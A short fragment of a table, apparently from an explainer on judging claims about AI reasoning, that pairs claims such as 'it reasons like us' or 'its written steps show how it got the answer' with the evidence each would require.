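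| "It will fail on anything new" | A definition of "new" chosen before the test, and failure on every kind of new problem even with enough memory and room to write. One clear success would refute the claim |
| "It reasons like us" | The same successes and mistakes as people on many kinds of problem, the same benefit from time and written notes, and evidence that the causes are similar |
| "Its written steps show how it got the answer" | Changing a step changes the answer in the way the step implies, and the text mentions any hints that affected the answer |
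| "It has learned the rule, so it reasons" | An analysis that identifies the rule inside the network, and evidence that the network uses it to draw conclusions in tasks other than the one it trained on |
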